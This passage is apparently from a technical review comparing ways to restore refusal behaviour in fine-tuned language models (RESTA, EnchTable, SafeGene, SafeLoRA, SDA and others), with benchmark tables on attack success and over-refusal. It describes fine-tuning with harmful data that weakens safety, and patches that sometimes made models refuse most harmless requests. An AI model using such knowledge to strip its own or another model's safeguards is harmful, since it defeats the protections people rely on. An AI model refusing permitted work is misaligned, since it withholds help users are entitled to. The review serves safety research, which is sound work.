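P is the projection onto the directions they keep, and α is the strength. The result is a low-rank vector, which, like a LoRA adapter, is confined to a small number of directions. The number of directions they keep in each layer depends on an entropy measure of how widely the safety information is spread.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, with harmful examples mixed into the training data. The model classified 63% of questions correctly but refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%, while LSSF reached 100% refusals with 64% accuracy. RESTA did far better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it reached 94% refusals and lowered accuracy only from 68% to 63%, so the accuracy lost with RESTA depends heavily on the model being repaired.

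In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of discarding directions. Further safety training raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but its score fell from 68.3 to 20.0 on a reasoning benchmark and from 81.7 to 35.0 on following instructions. When they added only the low-rank part of that training to the original model, it also refused 98% and scored 68.5 and 81.9 on the other two tests. Much of what safety training changes is therefore not needed to refuse these requests.

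### Rescaling the vector for each fine-tune

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, kept the whole vector but changed how they made and scaled it. They trained the harmful copy using a linear approximation of the model, in which outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. In an exactly linear model, the effects of a safety vector and a task vector would add up.

One method scales the safety vector to an overall size one tenth that of the change made by fine-tuning. It then weakens the vector further in layers where its main directions overlap with those of the fine-tuning change. This requires the weights from before fine-tuning, but not the training data.

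Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable on published fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B. They took the safety vector from an aligned model with the same architecture, and the method allows for fine-tunes that started from the base model and never had the aligned model's safety training. The EnchTable figures below are for the version that edits feed-forward layers, one of the two main components of each network block.

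| Published model | Unsafe answers: unrepaired | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score: unrepaired | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

RESTA worked well on the code model but made the medical model less safe and less accurate. EnchTable improved safety in all three cases with little loss in task performance. The repaired medical model may have become more cautious than the original, since it gave far fewer unsafe answers than Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 3.0%. However, none of the paper's eleven evaluation datasets measures over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests.

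The effect of a safety vector depends heavily on its scale, and adding more of it can make a model less safe. When Wu and colleagues added their vector to the code model without scaling it, the unsafe rate stayed at about 80% and the task scores did not change, so the unscaled vector was probably too small to have an effect. With scaling, the code model was safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct only when the multiplier was between about 0.10 and 0.14, and the unsafe rate began to rise again above roughly 0.12.

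### One vector for many fine-tunes

RESTA tested reuse because Bhardwaj and colleagues made one safety vector for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning, and applied each to all five tasks without rebuilding it. The later methods also reuse a safety component, but two of them adjust it to each fine-tuned model.

| Method | Made once | Worked out for each fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | One vector per host and type of fine-tuning | Nothing, apart from the optional DARE step |
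| SafeMERGE | One safety adapter per host | Which layers to merge |
| LSSF | Vector and projection, both from the aligned host | Nothing in the basic recipe |
| EnchTable | One vector per architecture | Overall scale and a factor for each layer |

None of these vectors works across model families. Wu and colleagues also repaired a Qwen2.5 model and a Mistral model, but they used a new vector for each architecture. On the Mistral model, EnchTable reduced the unsafe rate from 64.8% to 15.0%, while RESTA left it at 64.5%.

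The researchers testing the repair made most of the other fine-tuned models. In an outside test, RESTA raised mean Safety by 5.9 points on the eight public Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints that Han and Takahashi audited.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared plain task arithmetic with slower repairs on the same tests. They built the vector by training the host further on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They measured the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts.

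| Host and task | Original | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Fine-tuning again with a safety constraint | Training against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

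Task arithmetic raised the mildly damaged model's refusal rate well above its original level and left the others below theirs, as expected when the amount of safety added doesn't match the amount lost. The comparison is slightly unfair to task arithmetic, because applying the vector takes seconds, whereas both alternatives involve training and one requires the original fine-tuning data. Each figure comes from a single run, and a model that refuses more harmful prompts may also refuse more harmless ones.

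### Do safety and skill share the same directions?

All these methods would work best if safety occupied its own directions in weight space. Zhou and colleagues say it does, and describe a low-rank safety subspace (all the combinations of a small set of directions) that is "isolated from the model's general capabilities".

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and did not find one. They tested the main directions of change between a base model and its aligned version, and between a base model and a copy trained only on safe answers.

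Ponkshe and colleagues first fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and found that the same share of each change lay within the candidate subspace. Keeping only that part of the change made both mathematics training and harmful training more effective than keeping an equally large random part. They concluded that these directions are generally influential, not specific to safety.

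Next they trained on mathematics data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if that part contained the damage to safety. Removing the candidate directions also reduced mathematical skill more than removing random ones did.

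Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes with one another, because the candidates might have been the wrong directions. In the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training, although one would expect it to be between alignment and harmful training, since they push safety in opposite directions. Finally, they compared activations on mathematics prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. Activations on the two harmful sets were not consistently more similar to each other than to those on the mathematics prompts.

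These results are consistent with RESTA's failures. If safety and mathematics use the same directions, adding a full safety vector will often interfere with mathematical ability. The results also cast doubt on the reasoning behind SafeMERGE's cosine test, since equal shares of the harmful and useful changes lay in the alignment directions. However, SafeMERGE's own results show that the method can still pick useful layers to merge.

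The objection is weaker against LSSF. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the largest directions of each change, so they could have missed a small component that matters for refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts can also produce largely overlapping activations that still differ, on average, along one direction, and a refusal vector requires only that average difference. Ponkshe and colleagues also filtered changes made by fine-tuning and did not add a safety vector back to a damaged model.

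*Safety at One Shot* (2026) also supports the idea that safety involves few directions. It reports that the weight changes computed from a single refusal example overlap strongly with those computed from a whole batch, in every layer. But the model may also use those few directions for other things, so low rank alone doesn't establish that safety is separate. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) may help reconcile the findings. It argues that safety directions are hard to identify in raw activations, which mix many concepts, and easier to find once the concepts have been separated by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into more interpretable features.

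Seth and colleagues call the low-rank account "contested". Zhou and colleagues do not discuss the objection, and the two sides have not directly tested each other's claims. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with the low-rank part of safety training shows that refusals can rise without a loss of reasoning or instruction-following, as a repair requires. It does not show that the directions they kept affect only safety.

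## Safety adapters built once and reused across fine-tunes

A LoRA adapter is smaller and easier to detach than a full safety vector, so it is a better candidate for a safety module that a team builds once and adds to every model it fine-tunes.

Adapters also seem to harm a model's other abilities less than full training does. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 disguised harmful requests paired with safe answers. Training all the weights cut the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 40% to almost zero, but the model's mathematics score fell from 71.2 to 60.4. A LoRA adapter trained on the same data cut attack success to 7.8% and left the mathematics score at 70.2. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's changes being nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original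 weights. However, this experiment did not move the adapter to another model.

### How SafeGene makes its adapter

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, tested whether one adapter can serve several fine-tunes. They first made a less safe copy of an aligned model, using 320 harmful examples. They then froze the copy's weights and trained a LoRA adapter to make it behave like the original again. They trained the adapter so that the copy would answer harmful prompts safely, match the original model's next-token probabilities, and answer harmless prompts normally. The adapter is a learned, compact substitute for the difference between the two models, unlike RESTA's safety vector.

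The next step discards some layers of the adapter. With the adapter attached to the degraded copy, Wang and colleagues measure the average size of each layer's activations on harmful and on harmless text:

contrast = harmful average − γ × harmless average

γ sets how heavily activity on harmless text counts against a layer. The method keeps the 70% of layers with the highest contrast. Activation size is a crude guide to what a layer does, but on Qwen2.5-7B, keeping these layers gave a lower attack success rate than keeping a random 70%.

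Finally, they attach the adapter to a fine-tuned model and adjust its strength in each remaining layer:

change to layer ℓ = α<sub>ℓ</sub> × adapter's change to layer ℓ

Every α starts at 1. Wang and colleagues refit these scalars for each target using 64 harmful examples and 64 harmless ones from the target's own task, with a penalty for moving the scalars far from 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so this means fitting about 20 numbers, compared with millions for a new adapter.

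### Results on twenty fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues built one adapter for each of five chat models and fine-tuned each model separately on four tasks. The tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News), telling positive film reviews from negative ones (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four tasks and three benchmarks (BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal). The judge was Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model.

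| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.5% | 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 4.4 |
| Mean | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% | 11.5 |

Mean task accuracy was 90.1% both with and without the adapter. GLM-4-9B fine-tuned on news topics gained 5.9 points with the adapter, while the other 19 fine-tunes lost about a quarter of a point on average.

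The adapter lowered the average attack success rate of all twenty fine-tunes, but the reduction varied almost fivefold between models, partly because fine-tuning had weakened some models' safety more than others'. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's rate by only 3.5 points, and the adapter took it slightly below its original rate. But fine-tuning barely affected GLM-4-9B, and the adapter still halved its rate. The adapter therefore seems to add safety training even when the model hasn't lost any.

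Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, although they advise operators to check for it. Task accuracy is a weak substitute because news articles and film reviews rarely look like dangerous requests. A model could do well on tasks that use them and still refuse a harmless question about medicines.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-Flash, a general-purpose model, judge a sample of 2,400 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. It counted 56 successful attacks (2.3%) before fine-tuning, 80 (3.3%) after it and 11 (0.5%) with the adapter. This second judge saw only the answers, not the questions, which may explain some of the gap between the two judges. The adapter removed a quarter of the successful attacks by the first judge's count and most of them by the second's.

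### How much of this is reuse

Refitting the scalars uses data from the new task, so the main results don't show how well the finished adapter works by itself. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with an ablation (a test with one component removed) that fixed every scalar at 1. Attack success on BeaverTails, averaged over the four tasks, was 49.6% without the adapter, 36.0% with the scalars fixed and 34.6% after refitting. The adapter gave about nine tenths of the improvement without refitting. Refitting also raised mean task accuracy from 90.4% to 91.0%.

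This is good evidence of real reuse, since nothing in the fixed adapter depends on the target. But BeaverTails is a favourable benchmark for it, because the 320 examples that degraded the copy came from the BeaverTails training set and the judge was also trained on BeaverTails. On AdvBench, even the refitted adapter only reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 33.7% to 29.8%.

Wang and colleagues also transferred each adapter only to fine-tunes of the checkpoint it came from. They describe SafeGene as reusable within a "model family", but they built a separate adapter for each of the five models, including the two sizes of Qwen2.5. They did not try the adapters on a new release, as other researchers have with task adapters, or on a model from another family.

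The four tasks are also narrow, since each calls for short answers from a fixed set. The paper is motivated by medical, legal and financial assistants that their makers keep updating. A model has more opportunity to say something harmful in a long conversation, and several rounds of fine-tuning could move it further from the original than the single round did here.

### Editing the task update instead

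Other methods edit the changes that fine-tuning made, without using a safety adapter. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the cosine test that SafeMERGE later adopted. When a layer scores below the threshold, SafeMERGE mixes in a safety adapter, whereas Safe LoRA projects the task adapter's change onto the directions that alignment changed.

The projection matrices are the same for every fine-tune of a given chat model, and an operator can compute them from published weights without any training data. Only the choice of which layers to edit depends on the fine-tune. Hsu and colleagues needed to edit about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

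Choosing the threshold is difficult. Djuhera and colleagues searched values from 0.1 to 1.0 when they used SafeLoRA as a baseline. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, avoid the threshold by weakening suspect parts of the update gradually. They split each layer's update into four blocks, according to whether its input and output directions match those that alignment changed. They keep the block that matches on both sides and multiply each of the others by

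γ = 1 / (1 + E / E<sub>ref</sub>)

E is the block's energy, the sum of its squared weights. E<sub>ref</sub> is the energy of the fully matching block plus 5% of the whole update's energy. Suppose an update has a total energy of 10, with 2 in the matching block and 8 in a block that matches on neither side. E<sub>ref</sub> is then 2.5, and γ is 1 / (1 + 3.2), or about 0.24, so the second block keeps 24% of its strength. If the matching block had 9 and the second block had 1, the second block would keep 90%.

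To test this, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. They measured safety by the attack success rate on AdvBench and usefulness by the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval |
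|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA, no repair | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

With the same threshold of 0.5 on both models, SafeLoRA almost completely repaired Gemma but did nothing for Llama, so an operator can't assume that a setting that works on one model will work on another. CSULoRA did well on both, but these results come from single training runs, and the attack success rate is based on a search for refusal phrases, which doesn't measure whether an answer is harmful.

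SaLoRA needs to be in place before fine-tuning begins. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and find the 32 main directions in each layer's output. They then place a fixed matrix after the task adapter:

C = I − UUᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are the 32 directions. Multiplying the adapter's output by C removes its components along these directions, so the adapter has to learn its task without writing to the directions that the model uses for safe answers. The same matrix could serve many tasks, but it can't repair a fine-tune that someone else has already made.

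After Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, it gave harmful answers to 11.7% of test prompts with ordinary LoRA, 8.5% with SafeLoRA and 2.9% with SaLoRA. They tested on the AdvBench prompts they had not used to build the matrix, which closely resembled the ones they had used. SaLoRA did much worse in the table above, possibly because the training data was unsafe or because Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built it from a smaller set of 64 safety examples.

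Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods with SafeGene on their Qwen2.5-7B fine-tunes. On BeaverTails, the average attack success rate was 42.9% with SafeLoRA, 40.7% with SafeMERGE and 39.2% with SaLoRA. SafeGene's adapter with fixed scalars had a rate of 36.0%, so without any adjustment it did better than three methods that tailor something to each fine-tune. The other methods ran with default settings, which probably matters a lot for SafeLoRA.

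### Networks that write the correction

Another option is to reuse a network that produces a new correction for each fine-tune. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called neural weight translation. The researchers trained pairs of LoRA adapters in eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one adapter in each pair on data from the field alone, and the other on safety data as well. They then trained a translator network to turn the weights of the first into those of the second.

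The translator combines two networks. One makes small changes that preserve the adapter's knowledge, while the other makes large changes that produce more refusals but lose much of that knowledge. For each matrix in the adapter, a third network uses simple statistics of the weights to decide how to mix the two outputs:

new weights = (1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version

Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, translation cut the average attack success rate on held-out adapters from about 70% to 13%. The translated models' answers to harmless questions were about 88% similar to the originals. Removing a whole field from the translator's training raised attack success by at most 7 points. Each base model needed its own translator because a translator depends on the shapes and values of that model's adapters.

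The results were weaker on 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face. The share of misuse prompts that received a coherent harmful answer fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters became safer and two became less safe. Five of the 14 had been made for chat models, but the researchers attached them to base models without safety training, so the results for those five don't show how the repair would work in normal use.

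Arazzi and colleagues argue that no fixed correction could make adapters from different fields safe. They subtracted each unsafe adapter from its safe counterpart and compared the differences across fields. The average cosine similarity was 0.028, so the correction for a medical adapter was almost unrelated to the one for a legal adapter. But if a safety module had to match these differences, SafeGene's fixed adapter should have failed on most of its tasks, and it didn't.

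But many different weight changes can produce the same refusals, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that the medical correction would fail on a legal adapter. Arazzi and colleagues found that translation moved activations along a single refusal direction computed from the base model, and much further on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. SafeGene also strengthens chat models that still refuse many requests, while the translator has to supply refusals to base models that never had them. SafeGene's ablation tests more directly whether a fixed correction can work, though only for four similar tasks.

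In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) generate a monitor instead of new adapter weights. The monitor is a small side network that uses the host model's activations to determine whether to refuse the prompt. It adds 3–4% to the number of parameters and leaves the host's weights unchanged. The reusable part is a hypernetwork, which generates the side network's weights. To train the hypernetwork, they fine-tuned a chat model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model.

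For a new fine-tune, an operator runs 50 prompts from its task and averages the activations in each layer. The hypernetwork turns these averages into a complete side network in under a minute, without further training. Aliev and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 12 datasets, held out in groups of four. After fine-tuning, average rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks ranged from 19% to 31%. HyperSafe reduced them to 0.1% or less. Mean task accuracy fell by less than a point, although Llama lost about 3.5 points on two of the tasks.

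These rates are well below those of the original chat models, but the side networks may not be detecting harm. Their harmful training examples come from BeaverTails and their safe examples from the fine-tuning task, so a side network could succeed by flagging any prompt that doesn't look like the task. Such a network would block every AdvBench prompt but also refuse many harmless questions on other subjects. The accuracy tests can't rule this out because they use prompts from the task itself.

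Aliev and colleagues tested one form of direct reuse. They generated side networks for four LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B and moved them, unchanged, to models fine-tuned on the same datasets by training all the weights. The average harmful rate fell from 14.6% to 0.1%, and accuracy from 85.7% to 85.5%. A side network can therefore work on a model fine-tuned by a different method, at least when the data are the same.

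It is less clear how much the tailoring contributes to safety. When Aliev and colleagues left out the task-specific prompts, the harmful rate on four held-out Llama fine-tunes was still only 0.3%, but mean accuracy fell from 61.6% to 60.1%. The tailoring may mainly prevent false alarms. Copying one side network to all twelve fine-tunes would test this, but the paper's ablations don't include it.

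## One safety patch tested on public fine-tuned models

Researchers tested most of these repairs on models they had fine-tuned themselves. Han and Takahashi instead built one patch, called the Safety Direction Adapter (SDA), for each original model and attached it unchanged to the eight Llama-3.2-1B and four Qwen3-1.7B checkpoints from their audit. SDA uses nothing from the fine-tuned models, so this directly tests whether a finished module still works after other people have changed the model it was built for.

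### Storing a direction as a weight change

SDA starts from the aligned model's refusal direction, v, which Han and Takahashi measure at the last token before the answer and scale to length 1. For these small models, processing about 6,000 prompts takes one to two minutes on a single graphics card, because the model doesn't have to write any answers.

They then turn v into a change to the weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the change is

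ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The part in brackets measures how far W's output points along v for a given input. Multiplying by v puts that amount back along the same direction, and λ sets the strength. On the aligned model itself, the patch multiplies the part of the output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. ΔW has rank 1, so standard software can load and remove it like any other LoRA adapter. The technique could also weaken a model's safeguards, so Han and Takahashi plan to review the adapters for misuse and release them in stages.

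Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2. For some input, a matrix in the aligned model writes (0.5, 2.0), so the patch adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the first number. After fine-tuning, the matrix writes (0.3, 2.2) for the same input. The stored patch still adds 0.1 because it was computed from the aligned model's matrix, so the result is (0.4, 2.2). The patch helps only if the matrix still receives similar inputs after fine-tuning and later layers still use the first number to trigger refusal.

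Han and Takahashi tried six versions. Three take a single direction from a middle layer and apply it throughout the model, usually with λ at 1. The other three compute a separate direction for each layer and set λ to 0.2 for the small models. The researchers lowered λ when trial outputs broke down, but did not tune it on the test prompts. Their main results use one of the layer-by-layer versions, with harmful and harmless prompts from 14 of the 15 benchmarks in the audit.

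### Comparison with SafetyLock and RESTA

Han and Takahashi ran two other repairs, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the eight Llama checkpoints. RESTA adds a full safety vector to the weights. Zhu, Yang and colleagues designed SafetyLock to be extracted once from an original model and reused on its fine-tunes (*Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, 2024).

SafetyLock works on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each head, Zhu and colleagues train a small classifier to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones using the head's activations. They keep the heads with the most accurate classifiers (24 in Llama-3-8B). For each of these, they subtract the average activation on unsafe answers from the average on safe answers, and add a scaled version of the difference whenever the model runs. This offset is the same for every prompt, whereas the amount SDA adds depends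 on the input.

SafetyLock's developers tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning the model on Alpaca. SafetyLock reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 42.9% to 0.2%. The model still responded normally to 98.1% of 500 Alpaca prompts, compared with 99.4% without SafetyLock.

It did much worse on the public checkpoints. The table below gives the mean scores before patching and the change in points with each patch. Higher is better on every axis, and a fall in Excess means the models refused more harmless requests.

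| | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched score | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Change with SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| Change with RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Change with SDA | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SDA raised mean Safety to 59.3, above the original instruct model's 55.8. RESTA raised Safety less but was the only patch that reduced over-refusal, and the two had the same average score. None of the patches restored general ability to the original model's 16.9.

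With SafetyLock, the models accepted only about 16% of the harmless requests, down from 30%. Zhu and colleagues tested on everyday Alpaca prompts, so they could easily have missed this problem. The General score also fell to 1.1, although random guessing would get about 25% on its multiple-choice half, so the models had apparently almost stopped giving usable answers. Han and Takahashi set SafetyLock's strength to 6 without tuning it, which may have been too strong for models this small. The smallest model in Zhu and colleagues' main tests had 8 billion parameters.

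SDA also had an advantage in the comparison because its direction came from the same kinds of prompts as the test, whereas SafetyLock and RESTA used data released by their own developers. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to find directions and the other 40% to score the models, with no prompt in both sets. The comparison therefore doesn't show how SDA would perform on unfamiliar types of harmful request.

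The table shows only one of the six versions of SDA. The change in Safety with the other five ranged from −2.4 to +9.1 points, so the choice of version mattered more than the choice between these three methods.

### Over-refusal as a cost of patching

The trade-off between safety and over-refusal was sharper on the four Qwen fine-tunes. The six versions of SDA use three kinds of prompt data. "Contrast" is the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. "Plain average" uses all the prompts without subtraction. "Judged contrast" forms the two groups from judges' labels of the aligned model's answers to the prompts.

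| Version of SDA | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, contrast | +12.2 | +26.8 | −21.8 | −12.8 | +1.1 |
| One direction, plain average | +5.5 | +13.9 | −9.5 | −15.9 | −1.5 |
| One direction, judged contrast | +1.7 | +2.9 | −1.4 | −5.4 | −0.5 |
| Layer by layer, contrast | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Layer by layer, plain average | +5.7 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
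| Layer by layer, judged contrast | +1.6 | +6.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +2.0 |

A higher four-axis average doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The version with the largest safety gains left the Qwen models accepting only 4.6% of harmless requests, yet its average still rose. A model that refused every prompt would score about 100 on Safety and Cyber and 0 on the other two axes, for an average of 50. That is well above Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's 40.2 and close to the original Qwen's 51.0.

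The layer-by-layer versions had milder side effects, but they also used a much smaller λ. Han and Takahashi did not vary the strength separately, so the improvement may come from a weaker patch instead of better directions.

Steering vectors, which leave the weights unchanged, have a similar drawback. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with harmless prompts on sensitive topics also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. They then optimized the vector to preserve the steered model's behaviour on harmful prompts and the original model's behaviour on harmless ones. Full compliance on the harmless prompts rose to 61.3%, but the attack success rate rose to 27.5%, erasing most of the safety gain.

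Choosing another refusal direction doesn't avoid this problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven directions, and with all of them, refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts approached 100% at high strengths. Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so this experiment mainly tested whether the choice of harmful prompts matters.

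In the main version of SDA, the harmless prompts come from benchmarks of over-refusal and general ability. Han and Takahashi replaced these prompts with 2,427 everyday instructions from Alpaca and retested two models on which the patch had increased over-refusal. The two were Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama model, and hh_harmful, a Qwen model whose maker trained it on a harmful-dialogue dataset.

| Model and harmless prompts | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
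|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct, benchmarks | +0.5 | −2.4 | −4.8 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Vikhr-Instruct, Alpaca | +1.1 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| hh_harmful, benchmarks | +4.6 | +1.4 | −4.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| hh_harmful, Alpaca | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +2.8 |

With Alpaca, both models refused fewer harmless requests than they had without a patch. Han and Takahashi suggest that subtracting the benchmark average had pushed the models away from their normal behaviour on harmless questions. The fix is simple and promising, since it changes only the prompts used to find the direction. However, they chose these two models because the first patch had worked badly on them, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. They did not report results for the Alpaca version on the other ten models.

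### Which models the patch helped

SDA raised scores on the eight Llama checkpoints by an average of 2.3 points, but results varied widely. Three checkpoints got worse overall: code-instruct lost 2.0 points, Vikhr-Instruct 1.8, and CyberXP, a cybersecurity model, 1.1. Vikhr-Instruct and CyberXP had scored above the original instruct model before patching, so the patch had less to repair.

The patch produced its largest gains on Aegis-SFT-DPO (6.5 points) and the pre-instruct model (6.1 points). These models lacked, or probably lacked, the instruct version's safety training, which suggests that the patch can add some safety behaviour as well as restore what fine-tuning removed. The mean gain was only 1.6 points for the five checkpoints whose weights are close to the instruct model's.

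Results also varied on Qwen. DynaGuard, a model trained to check content against rules, gained 5.7 points, and the function-calling model Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 5.2. The other two barely changed. One of them, Sushi-Coder, gained 0.1 points overall, although it had seemed a good candidate for repair because of its large loss of Safety.

The drift in a model's refusal direction, measured by its cosine with the original, did not reliably predict how much the patch helped, even though the patch strengthens the original direction. A reliable predictor would be useful because it would avoid running thousands of prompts. The direction had drifted furthest in Aegis-SFT-DPO, which gained the most. Vikhr-Instruct and APIGen, another function-calling model, both had a cosine of 0.98, yet Vikhr-Instruct lost 1.8 points and APIGen gained 4.1. Across all 20 small and large checkpoints, the rank correlation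 between the cosine and the gain was between −0.3 and 0.3.

The amount a model had lost relative to the original predicted the gain from SDA somewhat better. In Han and Takahashi's figures for individual models, the rank correlation between the loss and the gain is about 0.5. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because an unpatched score that is too low by chance increases both the loss and the gain. Among the four Qwen models, the correlation was negative. Han and Takahashi recommend testing each model with and without the patch before a high-stakes release, which makes a ready-made module less convenient.

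### Tests on 8B and 27B models

Han and Takahashi also tested SDA on four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. They extracted new directions from each original model, so these experiments test whether the method works on larger models, not whether a patch transfers between sizes. They used the layer-by-layer contrast version and raised λ to 0.4 after trying it on a small set of prompts.

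| Original model | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Over-refusal rose more in the larger models than in the small ones, possibly because of the higher λ. Four of the eight larger models got worse overall. The small average gain on Llama came from one model trained on harmful dialogues, which improved by 5.8 points. The other three changed by −2.8, −0.8 and +0.1.

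A module can also fail to fit a model from its own lineage, as happened with CodeForged, a Qwen derivative. Its maker had pruned the model (removed some of its weights) before retraining it, so some attention matrices no longer matched the patch's shape. Han and Takahashi could apply only part of the patch, and the model's average fell by 2.8 points.

They did not try any patch on another model family. The refusal directions of the small Llama and Qwen models were nearly perpendicular at similar depths, with a cosine of about −0.05.

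### How far to trust the scores

All these results depend on the audit's three judges, which gave each answer one of two labels, such as "refusal" or "accept". They agreed unanimously on 22.4% of answers, less than the 25% expected from three coin flips. In a smaller sample, they were unanimous on 60% of knowledge questions but only 8% of the harmless prompts used to test over-refusal.

Han and Takahashi recalculated SDA's Safety gains using one judge at a time.

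| Source of labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +12.1 | −3.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +2.0 | −3.8 | +7.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.1 | −22.0 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The small Llama models, the paper's clearest success, showed a large Safety gain under the Qwen judge but none under the other two. The Qwen judge is the biggest of the three and may be the most accurate, but Han and Takahashi have no human labels to check this. Only the 27B models improved under all three judges. The single-judge rows leave out two small Llama checkpoints and one small Qwen checkpoint with inconsistent scores, but these omissions are unlikely to explain such large differences.

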